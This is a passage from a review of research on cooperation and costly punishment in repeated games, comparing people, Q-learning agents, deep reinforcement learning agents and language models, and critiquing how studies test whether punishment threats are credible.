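People cooperated more than the baseline algorithms in all 12 settings, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. With more exploration, the algorithms cooperated significantly more than people in two settings, those with δ = 0.95 and a reward of 40 or 48.

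Algorithms and people both generally cooperated more when the reward or δ was higher, as theory suggests. No equilibrium supports cooperation when δ = 0.50 and the reward is 32. In that case, the algorithms never cooperated, while people cooperated 8% of the time.

The widest gap was at δ = 0.75 with a reward of 40. Cooperation is an equilibrium there, since grim trigger needs only δ ≥ 0.4, but players must also be willing to risk it. If a player expects the other to play either grim trigger or always defect, grim trigger is worthwhile when the player thinks the other is at least 27% likely to play it too. At δ = 0.50, the required chance is 72%.

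People may bring that much trust with them from everyday life, but a Q-learner starts with a partner that moves at random. Against such a partner, defecting earns an average of 37.5 points a round and cooperating earns 26, and neither affects the partner's next move. So the first thing an agent can learn is to defect.

### Which strategies they use

The researchers could read the algorithms' strategies from their tables, but they had to estimate people's strategies from their moves. They used a statistical method that assumes each person follows one strategy from a fixed list, with occasional mistakes, and finds the mix of strategies that best fits the data. The estimates below, in per cent, are for two of the settings in which people cooperated often. For people, the figures for tit-for-tat and grim trigger include their longer-memory versions.

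| Strategy | People, δ = 0.90, reward 40 | Algorithms, same game | People, δ = 0.95, reward 48 | Algorithms, same game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 53 | 7 | 44 | 6 |
| Grim trigger | 30 | 0 | 49 | 0 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | – | 18 | – | 10 |
| Win-shift-lose-shift | – | 7 | – | 64 |
| Always cooperate | 3 | 6 | 0 | 7 |
| Always defect | 5 | 43 | 3 | 3 |

People cooperated mainly through tit-for-tat and grim trigger. The algorithms relied more on win-stay-lose-shift and win-shift-lose-shift, which people did not use.

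Much of the cooperation in both groups came from strategies that are not subgame-perfect when both players use them. Tit-for-tat is not subgame-perfect at any of the three rewards. Grim trigger can be, but the figures for people include lenient versions that punish only after two or three consecutive rounds with a defection. If both players are that lenient, either can defect once and lose nothing later. Plain grim trigger accounts for only 9% of people's strategies in the first setting and 7% in the second. Lenient strategies together, including lenient forms of tit-for-tat, account for about 43% and 63%.

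These human estimates are less certain than the algorithms' tables, because only the games in which somebody defected show how people punish.

An agent labeled "always defect" can defect in every observed round and still fail the test for subgame perfection because of what it would do off path. Some of the agents in this group would have continued to cooperate after a round of mutual cooperation, but they never reached one. At δ = 0.50 and a reward of 32, continuing to cooperate would be a mistake, because it earns 64 points in total, while defecting from mutual cooperation earns 75.

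### Win-shift-lose-shift

An agent playing win-shift-lose-shift cooperates only if both players defected in the previous round. Two such agents alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so they cooperate half the time. Win-shift-lose-shift was the algorithms' most common strategy at δ = 0.90 and 0.95 when the reward was 48.

No threat of punishment supports this cooperation. After mutual defection, both agents are supposed to cooperate. If one defects instead, both defect in the next round, as they would have without the deviation, and then both cooperate again. The defector gets 50 instead of the reward for mutual cooperation and loses nothing later, so the strategy fails the one-shot deviation check at every δ.

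If an experimenter forces that defection, one agent defects, both defect in the next round, and then both cooperate. The agents also defect every other round in normal play, so the joint defection is not a punishment. An experimenter who didn't compare the result with normal play could mistake it for a short punishment followed by forgiveness. Win-shift-lose-shift is therefore a simple example of den Boer and colleagues' objection.

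This mistake loses the agent more when the reward is lower. At δ = 0.95, an agent could increase its discounted total by defecting in every round against this partner. By not doing so, it gives up about 3% of the best possible total when the reward is 48, about 14% when it is 40 and about 24% when it is 32. This helps explain why the strategy is common only at the highest reward.

The partner loses much more than the deviating agent gains. With a reward of 48, two of these agents average 36.5 points each. If one switches to always defecting, its average rises to 37.5, but the other's falls to 18.5. An agent can therefore play close to a best response and still be very easy to exploit.

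Kasberger and colleagues explain how agents come to learn the strategy:

1. Both agents have learned to defect and keep getting 25 points.
2. If an agent's estimate for defecting after mutual defection drops below its estimate for cooperating, it switches to cooperation.
3. If the other agent happens to switch at about the same time, both start getting the reward for mutual cooperation, which raises their estimates for cooperating.
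4. Exploration fades before either learns that defecting would pay better.

In the last step, the agent has to overestimate how much a lone defection will reduce its later rewards. A lone defection leads to the same future as mutual cooperation, because both agents defect in the next round either way. With a reward of 48 and δ = 0.95, the agent keeps cooperating if it undervalues the future after a lone defection by just over 2 points, out of a total of more than 700. With a reward of 32, the error would have to be about 19 points.

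A tiny error about an off-path state can thus determine what agents do in every other round on path. Different starting estimates might prevent this error, but Kasberger and colleagues tried several sets and found broadly the same mix of strategies.

### More exploration

More exploration should reduce such errors, because agents then visit off-path states more often. With high rewards and high values of δ, win-shift-lose-shift became less common and win-stay-lose-shift more common when exploration was extensive. Win-stay-lose-shift was the leading strategy once random exploration alone would visit each entry at least 100 times.

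However, exploration also makes partners less predictable, which makes cooperation harder to establish. With δ = 0.90 and a reward of 40, raising the expected number of chance visits from 20 to 1,000 cut cooperation from 39% to 20%.

Kasberger and colleagues also trained agents that never stopped exploring and moved at random in at least 5% of rounds. After training, these agents cooperated 92% of the time at δ = 0.95 with a reward of 48, but only 3% of the time at δ = 0.90 with a reward of 40. In the most cooperative settings, more of them learned win-stay-lose-shift, but more also learned to cooperate unconditionally. So better information about off-path states did not always lead agents to learn credible punishment.

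At δ = 0.95 with a reward of 32, 92% of the agents that explored extensively learned to always defect. Kasberger and colleagues present this as a failure to learn win-stay-lose-shift, which they call subgame-perfect in this setting. But according to the earlier threshold table, win-stay-lose-shift is subgame-perfect at this δ only with the two higher rewards, and it is not subgame-perfect at any δ with a reward of 32.

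The paper's appendix doesn't support the claim either. It gives a threshold for grim trigger at each reward and another for when cooperation is the less risky choice, but none for win-stay-lose-shift. Grim trigger would have worked at a reward of 32, so the agents there did miss a cooperative equilibrium, but they were right not to settle on win-stay-lose-shift.

Extending the agents' memory to two or three rounds had a limited effect. They mostly learned to always defect or to play versions of tit-for-tat and win-shift-lose-shift, and almost never learned grim trigger.

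### New partners

In the experiments so far, each agent trained with a single partner, whereas people in the laboratory met a new partner after each game. Kasberger and colleagues therefore also trained agents on many separate games, each ending at a random point.

When the same two agents kept playing each other, their strategies stayed much the same. When ten agents changed partners after each game, win-shift-lose-shift disappeared and grim trigger, which people also use, became the main cooperative strategy. Cooperation fell, moving further from people's level, and stayed below 10% except at δ = 0.95 with a reward of 40 or 48.

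The way agents explore probably explains part of this. In a single endless game, two grim-trigger agents with one round of memory stop cooperating as soon as one of them tries defecting. They resume only if both happen to try cooperating in the same round. If each does so by accident in 0.5% of rounds, both will do so together once in 40,000 rounds on average. Calvano and colleagues give a similar reason for never seeing grim trigger among their pricing agents.

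The agents escape this trap when a new game starts, but that can't be the whole explanation, because pairs that started new games with the same partner still relied mainly on the other strategies. Win-shift-lose-shift also depends on two agents changing their behaviour at about the same time, which is much less likely when each keeps meeting different partners. Kasberger and colleagues note that the longer training in the larger groups may also have affected the results.

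Which way of matching agents is correct depends on the situation. Two pricing algorithms in the same market may face each other for years, while an agent that serves many customers may rarely meet the same one twice. Testers should not apply a result from one situation to the other.

### Equilibria that agents can learn but rarely do

A folk theorem by Askenazi-Golan and colleagues shows that learning agents can learn a strict subgame-perfect equilibrium if they start close enough to it. "Strict" means that any single departure makes the player worse off. Because the theorem depends on where the agents start, it doesn't necessarily contradict these results.

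Two grim-trigger players meet this condition in the standard game at δ = 3/4, where a player loses at least 13 points from any single departure. Because these losses are well above zero, each player's best move stays the same even if the other follows the strategy slightly imperfectly, so a learner that starts near the equilibrium is pushed towards it.

How reliably a partner must punish to deter defection depends on the equilibrium. Suppose a partner always cooperates after mutual cooperation but sometimes cooperates when it should punish. Against a partner using grim trigger, defecting becomes worthwhile only when the partner fails to punish in about 47% of the rounds in which it should. With win-stay-lose-shift, a failure rate of 11% is enough, because a defector loses only 1.25 points even when the partner always punishes as it should.

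The agents in the simulations start much further away. A partner that moves at random fails to punish half the time and defects after mutual cooperation half the time. Learning from such a partner pushes an agent towards defection. Permanent mutual defection is also a strict subgame-perfect equilibrium, so the theorem applies to it too and doesn't predict which equilibrium agents will reach from a random start.

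Calvano and colleagues' pricing agents also have to learn the right action in 225 states, most of which they stop visiting as exploration fades. An experimenter could separate the two problems by filling the agents' tables with the values of a known equilibrium before training. If the agents keep those strategies once training starts, the equilibrium is stable and the difficulty is finding it.

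## Deep reinforcement learning agents that can punish

A Q-table needs a row for every state, so it only works in small games. In Coins, a simple game on a 5 × 5 board, two players and one coin can be arranged in roughly 30,000 ways, even without counting what the players remember. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network that takes a description of the situation and outputs a value or a probability for each move. Researchers can't list all of a network's responses and check whether the agent could do better by departing from each one, so they have to observe what the agent does in situations they choose.

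Some of these games have a separate punishing action. In others, including Coins, a player can punish only through a series of ordinary moves, such as repeatedly taking coins the other player wants.

### Where the punishment comes from

An agent in these experiments may punish for one of three reasons:

- **It learned to from its own reward.** Punishing costs the agent something, and any benefit has to come from how others behave later.
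- **The designer rewards it.** The agent gets a bonus for punishing a wrongdoer, so punishing may pay at once.
- **The designer built it in.** A programmed rule decides when the agent punishes, although training may settle details such as what counts as a defection.

An experiment can show whether agents find equilibrium threats by themselves only if they learn to punish from their own reward. If a bonus for punishing more than covers its cost, even an agent that gives no weight to future reward will punish, including in a known last round. An agent with a built-in rule to punish does so whether or not it gains. Experiments with bonuses or built-in rules can still show whether punishment deters others.

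### An agent built to retaliate

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, built an agent that plays a version of tit-for-tat in games like Coins. In Coins, a player gets 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. The two earn the most in total if each takes only coins of their own colour.

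They called the agent amTFT, for "approximate Markov tit-for-tat". It works as follows:

1. Two agents train together, each on its own points. They learn to grab every coin, which gives amTFT its defecting policy.
2. Two more agents train together, each on the sum of both players' points. They learn to leave each other's coins alone, which gives amTFT its cooperative policy.
3. In play, amTFT starts with the cooperative policy. If its partner makes a move that this policy would not have made, amTFT simulates how the game would continue after that move and after the recommended one. The difference in the partner's points is what the partner gained by deviating.
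4. amTFT keeps a running total of these gains. Once the total passes a threshold, it switches to the defecting policy for enough turns to cost the partner more than it gained, and then goes back to cooperating.

Measuring gains instead of comparing moves matters because a player can walk to a coin by several harmless routes. Lerer and Peysakhovich also tried a grim-trigger agent that defected forever after any unexpected move. Two such agents averaged 2 points each, the same as two defectors, while two amTFT agents averaged 63.

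The table shows what a partner earned in Coins, on average, by always cooperating or always defecting.

| Partner plays against | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that always cooperates | 68 | 109 |
| amTFT | 65 | 32 |
| An agent that always defects | −56 | 2 |

amTFT therefore deters defection. A new learner trained against a frozen amTFT agent also learned to cooperate, while one trained against an unconditional cooperator learned to exploit it.

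It is less clear that amTFT gains by punishing. Against a constant defector, it averaged −14 points, compared with −56 for an unconditional cooperator. But amTFT might do better to forgive a partner that defects briefly and then returns to cooperation, as in the tit-for-tat example. Lerer and Peysakhovich proved, under certain assumptions, that the partner does best to cooperate until amTFT starts punishing. They did not prove that amTFT does best to punish, because they wanted a good strategy for one agent, not an equilibrium.

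amTFT's policies and switching rule are fixed after training, so its readiness to punish can't fade during long cooperation. The experiments tested it against permanent defectors and learners, but not against a partner that was forced to deviate once and then resumed its normal strategy.

### Punishment that depends on results

A more recent method also builds punishment in, but makes it less likely when it isn't working. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026), each agent first trains a network to identify which of another player's moves would hurt it most. The researchers then freeze this network and use a formula to decide when and how heavily the agent punishes, so the agent's learned policy chooses only its ordinary moves. Worse defections bring larger fines, and the chance of punishing starts at 100% and falls if earlier punishments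 haven't reduced the other player's defections.

Tang and colleagues tested the method in a repeated public goods game and four grid games: Coins, a snow-clearing game, a stag hunt and a foraging game. A full-strength punishment took the same number of points from the punisher as from the target, for example 1.1 each in Coins and 0.4 each in the stag hunt. They compared the method with seven others that also allowed punishment. Four were existing learning methods with an added punishing action, two gave agents artificial rewards for punishing, and one trained a separate punishing network on the group's total reward.

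The adaptive method performed best overall, and several of the others failed. In Coins, for example, agents using one of the methods with artificial rewards ended up punishing every move and never learned to collect coins.

The agents needed to identify defections correctly. When Tang and colleagues replaced the trained detection network with a random one, the group's total in Coins fell from 24.6 to 0.01. Keeping the chance of punishing at 100% made almost no difference when the agents trained together, because they soon stopped defecting. These totals exclude fines and punishment costs, so they don't show whether the groups were better off overall.

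Tang and colleagues' analysis of the public goods game explains why agents contribute, but not why they would choose to punish. Each of five players can contribute 1 point, which is tripled and shared equally, so a contributor gets back 0.6 and loses 0.4. If each of the other four fines a free-rider more than 0.1, an agent does better by contributing than by free-riding. The cost of punishing doesn't affect this comparison because the agent's policy doesn't decide whether to punish.

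In the experiment, each fine was 0.7 and cost the punisher 0.7. If one of the four punishers did not punish, it would save 0.7, and the other three would still fine the free-rider a total of 2.1, more than the 0.4 it gained by free-riding. The formula has no penalty for failing to punish, so this appears to be unprofitable punishment, although Tang and colleagues did not test whether it is.

The method stays ready to punish after cooperation is established, because the formula counts a very low rate of defection as success. But against an opponent that never stops defecting, the chance of punishment falls to about 10% after ten measuring periods. This saves the punisher from wasting points, but it also lets an opponent that holds out long enough escape most of the punishment. The learning opponents in the tests moved towards cooperation rather than holding out. Tang and colleagues did not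 train an opponent to exploit this weakness, and they did not force a one-time deviation between agents that had learned to cooperate.

Building punishment into agents doesn't guarantee cooperation. In *Emergence of cooperation under punishment* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), cooperating Q-learners automatically punished neighbouring defectors with a fixed probability. When the cost to the punisher was high and the penalty was small, cooperation was almost zero, compared with about 47% without punishment.

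### Paying agents to punish

Dasgupta and Musolesi (2025), in *Investigating the impact of direct punishment on the emergence of cooperation*, let agents decide whether to punish but gave them a bonus for punishing defectors. Five agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs for 2,000 episodes of ten rounds. Each agent used separate networks to choose its moves in the dilemma, its punishments and, in some conditions, its partners.

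The experiment compared direct punishment, in which agents could punish their own partner, third-party punishment, in which agents outside the pair could punish, and a combination of both. Each of the three versions ran with random partners and with partners that agents chose by reputation, giving six conditions, each repeated 20 times. Cooperating or punishing a defector improved an agent's public reputation, and defecting or punishing a cooperator damaged it.

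Punishing cost 10 points and took only 3 from the target. The researchers tried two bonuses:

| Bonus for punishing a defector | Punisher's net result | What the agents learned |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | −3 | Not to punish, and to defect |
| 12 | +2 | To punish defectors, and mostly to cooperate |

Both results held in all six conditions.

With the larger bonus, agents using direct punishment often punished cooperators at first. They began to learn to punish defectors after about 140 episodes, and cooperation rose quickly from about episode 350. Third-party punishment led to more cooperation than direct punishment, and allowing both led to the most. However, groups with both kinds of punishment earned the least in total because they kept punishing some cooperators, which each time reduced the combined earnings of the two agents involved by 13 points. Groups with direct punishment and partner choice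 earned the most.

Agents that could choose their partners learned to pick cooperators. Partner choice helped groups with direct punishment but slightly slowed learning in groups with third-party punishment. Reputation alone was not enough for cooperation, since all agents defected when Dasgupta and Musolesi removed both punishment and partner choice.

The researchers report no tests with forced deviations, although they could easily have checked the version with direct punishment and random partners. In that version, the networks that chose moves and punishments received as input only what the two players had just done. Each network had four possible inputs, so the researchers could have listed its response to each, as with a Q-table.

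An earlier study, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), gave punishers a much larger bonus. Groups of eight agents played in a grid world with 24 types of berry. One type was poisonous and, after a delay, reduced the value of every later berry from 4 points to 1. In some populations, eating it was taboo, and the game visibly marked any agent that did. An agent that fired a punishing beam lost 20 points, and its target lost 35. If the target was marked, the punisher also earned 35, for a net gain of 15.

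Agents first learned to stop hitting unmarked targets, then got better at hitting marked ones. Punishment became less common once they learned to avoid the taboo berry. Without a taboo, they never learned to avoid the poison. However, Dasgupta and Musolesi point out that berries were plentiful and the game was not a social dilemma. The poison harmed only the agent that ate it, so the experiment shows that agents can learn to enforce a rule for a bonus, but not that punishment overcomes selfishness. Köster and colleagues do not report forcing any violations after training.

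### Learning to punish without a profit

Dasgupta and Musolesi's smaller bonus comes closer to testing whether agents learn costly punishment from their own reward. The bonus still offset part of the punisher's loss, but the punisher had to earn back the other 3 points through other agents' later behaviour, and no population learned to do this.

This was the right outcome in one of the six conditions, which combined direct punishment with random partners. The agents' later choices there did not depend on who had punished, so a punisher could not recover the loss and should never have punished. In the other five conditions, agents could see reputations and might have favoured those who punished defectors. They did not, which is more informative but still consistent with subgame perfection, because never punishing and always defecting can also be an equilibrium.

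Tang and colleagues' comparison with independent learners gives similar results. These learners could punish, received no bonus for doing so and trained only on their own reward. They did not learn to punish effectively in any of the four grid games. In the stag hunt, for example, they hunted hares alone instead of cooperating to catch a stag. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because Tang and colleagues did not work out whether credible costly punishment was possible at the agents' discount factor, and because they ran each method only five times per game.

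Even withdrawing cooperation can be hard to learn. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained simple agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a 95% chance of another round. The agents remembered one round and started each game as if both players had just cooperated. They reliably learned to cooperate only when the payoffs made cooperation the better move within a single round, and the game was therefore no longer a dilemma. The Q-learners in the previous section did better in some settings, so the failure depends partly on the payoffs and the learning method.

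### Does unused punishment decay?

If punishment works, agents rarely need it and so get little practice. For example, if a partner defects once in 100 rounds and an agent tries withholding punishment in 5% of those cases, the agent sees the result of withholding only once every 2,000 rounds on average.

A Q-table's estimates for situations that no longer occur stay unchanged. A neural network uses the same weights for every situation, so training on peaceful rounds can also change how the agent would respond to a defection. The agent could therefore lose its ability to punish without ever learning that punishment is unprofitable. Defection might then return and give the agent practice at punishing again, which would produce cycles of cooperation and defection.

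Rare defections could also preserve punishment. If punishing loses an agent points, the agent has to punish repeatedly to learn to stop. It has no occasion to do so if its threat always deters others from defecting.

There is good evidence that cooperation leaves gaps in what agents learn. Lerer and Peysakhovich tried to replace amTFT's simulations with a network that estimated how much a partner gained by deviating. Cooperative agents never took each other's coins, so ordinary training gave the network no examples of deviation. Its estimates became accurate enough only after extra training in which one player mixed cooperative, defecting and random moves. This result concerns agents' ability to recognise defection, not their willingness to punish it.

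Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest a similar explanation for why agents with third-party punishment kept punishing some cooperators. Cooperation rose so quickly that the agents may have seen too few defectors to learn whom to punish. After about episode 750, groups with direct punishment and random partners also went through small cycles in which cooperation rose and then free-riding returned.

These cycles are consistent with unused punishment decaying, but they don't establish it. The researchers measured punishment as a share of all opportunities to punish, including those where the target had cooperated. If agents punished every defection and no cooperation, a fall in defection from 80% to 10% would lower this share by the same amount, even if the agents were just as willing to punish defectors. Testing for decay requires measuring the share of defections that agents punish.

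Throughout training, the punishing network chose at random in at least 20% of its decisions, compared with 1% for the network that played the dilemma. Dasgupta and Musolesi picked these values by searching for the settings that gave the agents the highest joint reward, so punishing may need more continued practice. However, the search varied several settings at once and can't isolate the effect of practice.

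Köster and colleagues observed that some populations with a single taboo learned to punish only marked agents but later relapsed into punishing unmarked ones. Populations with a second taboo, against a harmless berry, did not relapse. The extra taboo gave them more practice at punishing early in training.

A lack of continued practice can't fully explain the relapses, though. Later in training, the populations with two taboos broke fewer rules than those with one, so they had fewer violators to punish, yet they still punished accurately. Early practice may have made their behaviour more stable. The relapsing populations also punished too many innocent agents, whereas we might expect agents that had forgotten how to punish to let violators go. Köster and colleagues leave the cause open and note that such instability is common in deep reinforcement learning.

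The idea that unused punishment decays through lack of practice is therefore still a conjecture. An experimenter could test it by saving copies of the agents at intervals after cooperation is established, forcing one deviation against each copy and recording how often it punishes. A second group could train the same way but face occasional forced deviations during training. If punishment fades only in the group trained without forced deviations, lack of practice is the likely cause. If it fades in both groups, the agents may be learning that punishing lowers their own payoff, which the experimenter can check by comparing their payoffs from punishing and from withholding punishment.

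## Language-model agents and costly punishment

A language model is a program that learns to predict text. An experimenter can have one play a game by writing the rules and the history of play into a prompt and reading the next move from the model's reply. The model needs no training in the game, so these experiments are quick to run, but their results are hard to interpret.

A reinforcement learner starts training with no information about the game. A language model's training text usually covers the prisoner's dilemma and tit-for-tat, so the model may repeat a familiar answer instead of working out which action gives the highest payoff. It has also learned from the writing of people, many of whom resent cheats, and its developers usually train it further to follow instructions. In the contribution game, Teo found that models with this extra training contributed more in the first round than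 models without it. If a language model punishes a free-rider, it may be protecting its future payoffs, imitating people or repeating a textbook answer.

Unlike a reinforcement learner, a language model has no reason to earn points unless the prompt tells it to. Only some of the experiments below give this instruction. In this section, a punishment is "unprofitable" if it loses the punisher points, whether or not the prompt told the model to earn them.

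The experimenter has to infer a language model's strategy from its moves, preferably in games against scripted opponents. Because the model's replies vary, each situation has to be repeated many times.

### A punishment stage without a gain in cooperation

In June 2026, Teo had language models play ten rounds of the contribution game under Herrmann and colleagues' rules. The models were from the Qwen 2.5 family and had 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. All four players in a group used the same model. The table shows average contributions in the last round, out of 20 tokens.

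| Parameters (billions) | No punishment stage | With punishment stage | Who received more punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 | Little difference |
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 | High contributors |
| 3 | 11.5 | 9.1 | Little difference |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 | High contributors |
| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 | High contributors |
| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 | Low contributors |

In the human data that Teo used for comparison, the punishment stage raised last-round contributions from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens. This comparison exaggerates the difference between people and models, because people's contributions had collapsed without punishment and the models' had not. The 7-billion-parameter model could have gained at most 4.4 tokens. But the other models had room to gain at least 7, and their contributions fell too.

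At three of the six sizes, the models punished high contributors more than low ones, as some people in Muscat and Athens did. Revenge doesn't explain this, because the punishment an agent received was almost unrelated to what it gave out in the next round. Teo says that the models with the strongest pattern already showed it in the first round. That is true of the 1.5-billion- and 14-billion-parameter models, but the 7-billion-parameter model began by punishing low contributors more. Teo treats these results on targeting as provisional because they also changed with the wording.

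Teo gave the same action four names: "punishment", "deduction", "fee" and "points". The 14-billion model's last-round contributions ranged from 5.9 tokens under "points" to 10.7 under "punishment", a difference of 4.8 tokens, which is twice the largest effect of adding the punishment stage. The with-punishment figures in the table match those for "deduction". Under "fee", the 7-billion model contributed 16.0 tokens, slightly more than without punishment, so even the finding that adding the stage did not raise contributions at any model size depends on the label.

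Teo attributes the fall in cooperation to the economic cost of punishment, because harsher names did not consistently lower contributions. The experiment can't establish this because the cost never varied.

It also can't show which punishments earned back their cost. To break even, a punisher must raise the target's later contributions by 2.5 tokens for each token spent. Contributions fell overall, so most punishments probably lost tokens. To find out, Teo would have to report how targets responded and how much agents punished in the tenth round, when no punisher could recover the cost. The punishment amounts are also uncertain, because the software recorded zero whenever it couldn't read a model's decision.

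Teo also tested, in the game without punishment, whether the models' contributions depended on how the game would end. The 32-billion-parameter model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had an 80% chance of continuing after each round than when it had exactly ten rounds. Smaller models did not respond to the difference. But even the 32-billion-parameter model almost always contributed its usual amount when the prompt announced the final round. Teo concludes that it associates open-ended games with cooperation but does not reason backwards from a known end. More capable models may do so, and Teo cites a 2026 benchmark by Affonso in which 25 models largely stopped cooperating in the last round of a finite game.

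### Choosing an institution without using its punishments

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play for 15 rounds, choosing in each round whether to join a group that allowed punishment. Each group's contributions were multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally among its members. In the group that allowed punishment, members could also spend 1 token to take 3 from another member or to give another member 1.

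The researchers ran the experiment between January and March 2025 on conventional models and on reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The table compares some of the results with those of a 2006 experiment on people. A free-rider is an agent that contributed 5 tokens or fewer out of 20.

| Players | Average contribution | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Free-riders |
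|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% by the end | 1.66 | Near 0% by the end |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 | 29.5% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 | 69.3% |

The first three models are conventional, and the last two are reasoning models. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models often fail to cooperate, while conventional ones succeed by rewarding contributors instead of punishing free-riders.

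The results don't show whether the conventional models would have punished a free-rider, because they never played with one. They may have been willing to punish but had no occasion to. To find out, the experimenters could have replaced one of the seven agents with a scripted player that contributes nothing.

The ratio of punishments to rewards also doesn't show how many of each an agent gives. An agent that gives one punishment and two rewards has the same ratio as one that gives ten punishments and twenty rewards. A preference for rewards may be sensible, because a reward only moves a token from one member to another, while a punishment destroys 4 tokens. For a self-interested agent, though, giving either is a loss unless it improves how others behave later.

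The researchers varied the cost of punishment relative to its damage, in single runs with two models. In one run, they raised the cost of removing 3 tokens from 1 token to 3. In another, they reduced the damage to 1 token for each token spent. Llama contributed more than 18 tokens in both runs. The o1-mini agents contributed an average of 3.3 tokens when punishment cost more and 6.1 when it did less damage, compared with 5.4 in the original game. But the researchers did not report how often the agents punished under each setting, so we can't tell whether the agents weighed the cost.

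The last round doesn't help either, because the prompts give the current round number but don't say when the game ends. An agent that punished in round 15 might have expected to benefit in round 16.

The researchers also tried describing the game as a community project. With this wording, free-riding by o1-mini fell from 69% to 46%, but Llama still cooperated far more than o1-mini. This was a single run, so there is little reason to trust the exact percentages.

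### Does reasoning make models punish less?

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) provides evidence on reasoning from simpler games. It compares conventional and reasoning models from four companies, with 100 trials of each model in each game. In both punishment games, a model could pay 6 points to take 30 from someone who had behaved selfishly.

In the second-party game, the model had given its partner 50 points, which the game doubled, but the partner had given nothing back. In the third-party game, the model saw one participant gain 30 points by making another lose 50. The table shows how many times out of 100 the models punished.

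| Model | Punished its own partner | Punished on another's behalf |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 | 98 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 4 | 59 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash-Thinking (reasoning) | 74 | 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 79 | 100 |

Reasoning models from OpenAI and Google punished less than their non-reasoning counterparts in both games. The reasoning versions of DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude punished less in the second-party game but more in the third-party game. Li and Shirado find that reasoning has a consistent effect on cooperation but not on punishment.

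Their evidence on cooperation is also stronger than their evidence on punishment, because they varied how much a single model reasoned. GPT-4o contributed to a group project in 96% of trials when it answered directly and in 33% when the prompt asked for 15 steps of reasoning. They did not repeat this test for punishment, where most of their evidence compares pairs of models that may differ in more than how much they reason.

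GPT-4o's results are odd for an agent that punishes to protect its own future earnings. It usually did not punish its own partner, but almost always spent the same amount to punish somebody who had done it no harm. The size of the penalty may explain part of this. In the third-party game, the 30-point penalty exactly cancelled the offender's gain. In the second-party game, the partner had kept 50 points by not giving and would still have been 20 points ahead after the penalty, so the threat of it would not deter a self-interested partner.

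The prompts also described one offence as failing to give and the other as taking, so the results can't separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of the description.

In every game, the prompt also stated that future interaction was "uncertain". A model could expect to recover its 6 points only if it assumed it would meet the offender again. Telling the models that they would never meet the offender again would have removed this ambiguity.

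### Punishing strangers at a loss

In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) removed that chance of recovering the cost by using new players in every trial and making this clear in the instructions. In each of 60 trials, one player divided 30 points with another, keeping between 15 and 20. A language model or a person then received 10 points and could pay a price between 0 and 9 points to reduce the first player's earnings to zero.

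The design paired each of six divisions with each of ten prices, so 45 trials combined an unfair division with a positive price. A self-interested observer would never punish in those trials, because anyone who punished gave up points they could not recover.

The researchers tested GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 in June and July 2025, with 1,017 simulated participants per model, and compared them with 1,017 people. All four models punished more often than people did. People punished more as the division became more unequal and less as the price of punishing rose. The models' punishment jumped as soon as the division changed from 15–15 to 16–14 and stayed high at more unequal divisions. Their response to price was generally weaker than people's, and GPT-3.5 punished more when punishing cost more. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, responded to price more than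 the other two models but less than people.

This is good evidence that the models lost points by punishing, but weaker evidence that they were irrational. Each model played the part of one of the human participants, and its prompt gave that person's age, gender and psychological test scores, including sensitivity to injustice. A model that lost points by punishing may have been imitating that person accurately. Liu and colleagues also ran the models without these descriptions and found that they behaved less like people.

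Participants normally reported their feelings before deciding whether to punish. When the researchers removed these questions, both people and models punished less. Punishment fell more in three of the four models than in people, and about as much in o3-mini.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models use something like emotion to make decisions. A simpler explanation is that asking a model about feelings prompts it to give them weight. In either case, such questions can affect the decision, so an experimenter can't treat them as a neutral way to observe it.

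### Why the results disagree

These experiments seem to contradict one another, but they offered the agents different choices.

| Study | Price of punishment | Alternative to punishing | Could the punisher recover the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teo | 1 token removes 3 | Do nothing | Yes, until round 10 |
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | 1 token removes 3 | Reward somebody or do nothing | Yes, as far as the agents knew |
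| Li and Shirado | 6 points remove 30 | Do nothing | The prompt leaves it open |
| Liu and colleagues | 0 to 9 points remove everything the offender kept | Do nothing | No |

Some models appear in more than one study, and comparing their results helps show how study design affects punishment. DeepSeek-V3 punished in at least 90% of Li and Shirado's trials, but gave about 20 rewards for every punishment in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game. GPT-4o punished on another's behalf in 98% of trials, but hardly punished when it could give rewards and nobody was free-riding.

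When a short game presents a model with an offence and a choice of whether to punish it, punishment is obviously the topic. In a longer game, the model has to detect the offence and choose punishment over other responses. A high rate of punishment in short games therefore doesn't predict how often the same model will punish in a long one.

OpenAI's and Google's reasoning models punished less in Li and Shirado's games, which fits Liu and colleagues' finding that reasoning models respond more to price. But DeepSeek-R1, also a reasoning model, punished in all 100 of Li and Shirado's third-party trials, so reasoning alone does not reliably stop a model from punishing at a loss.

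### Repeated games without a punishment stage

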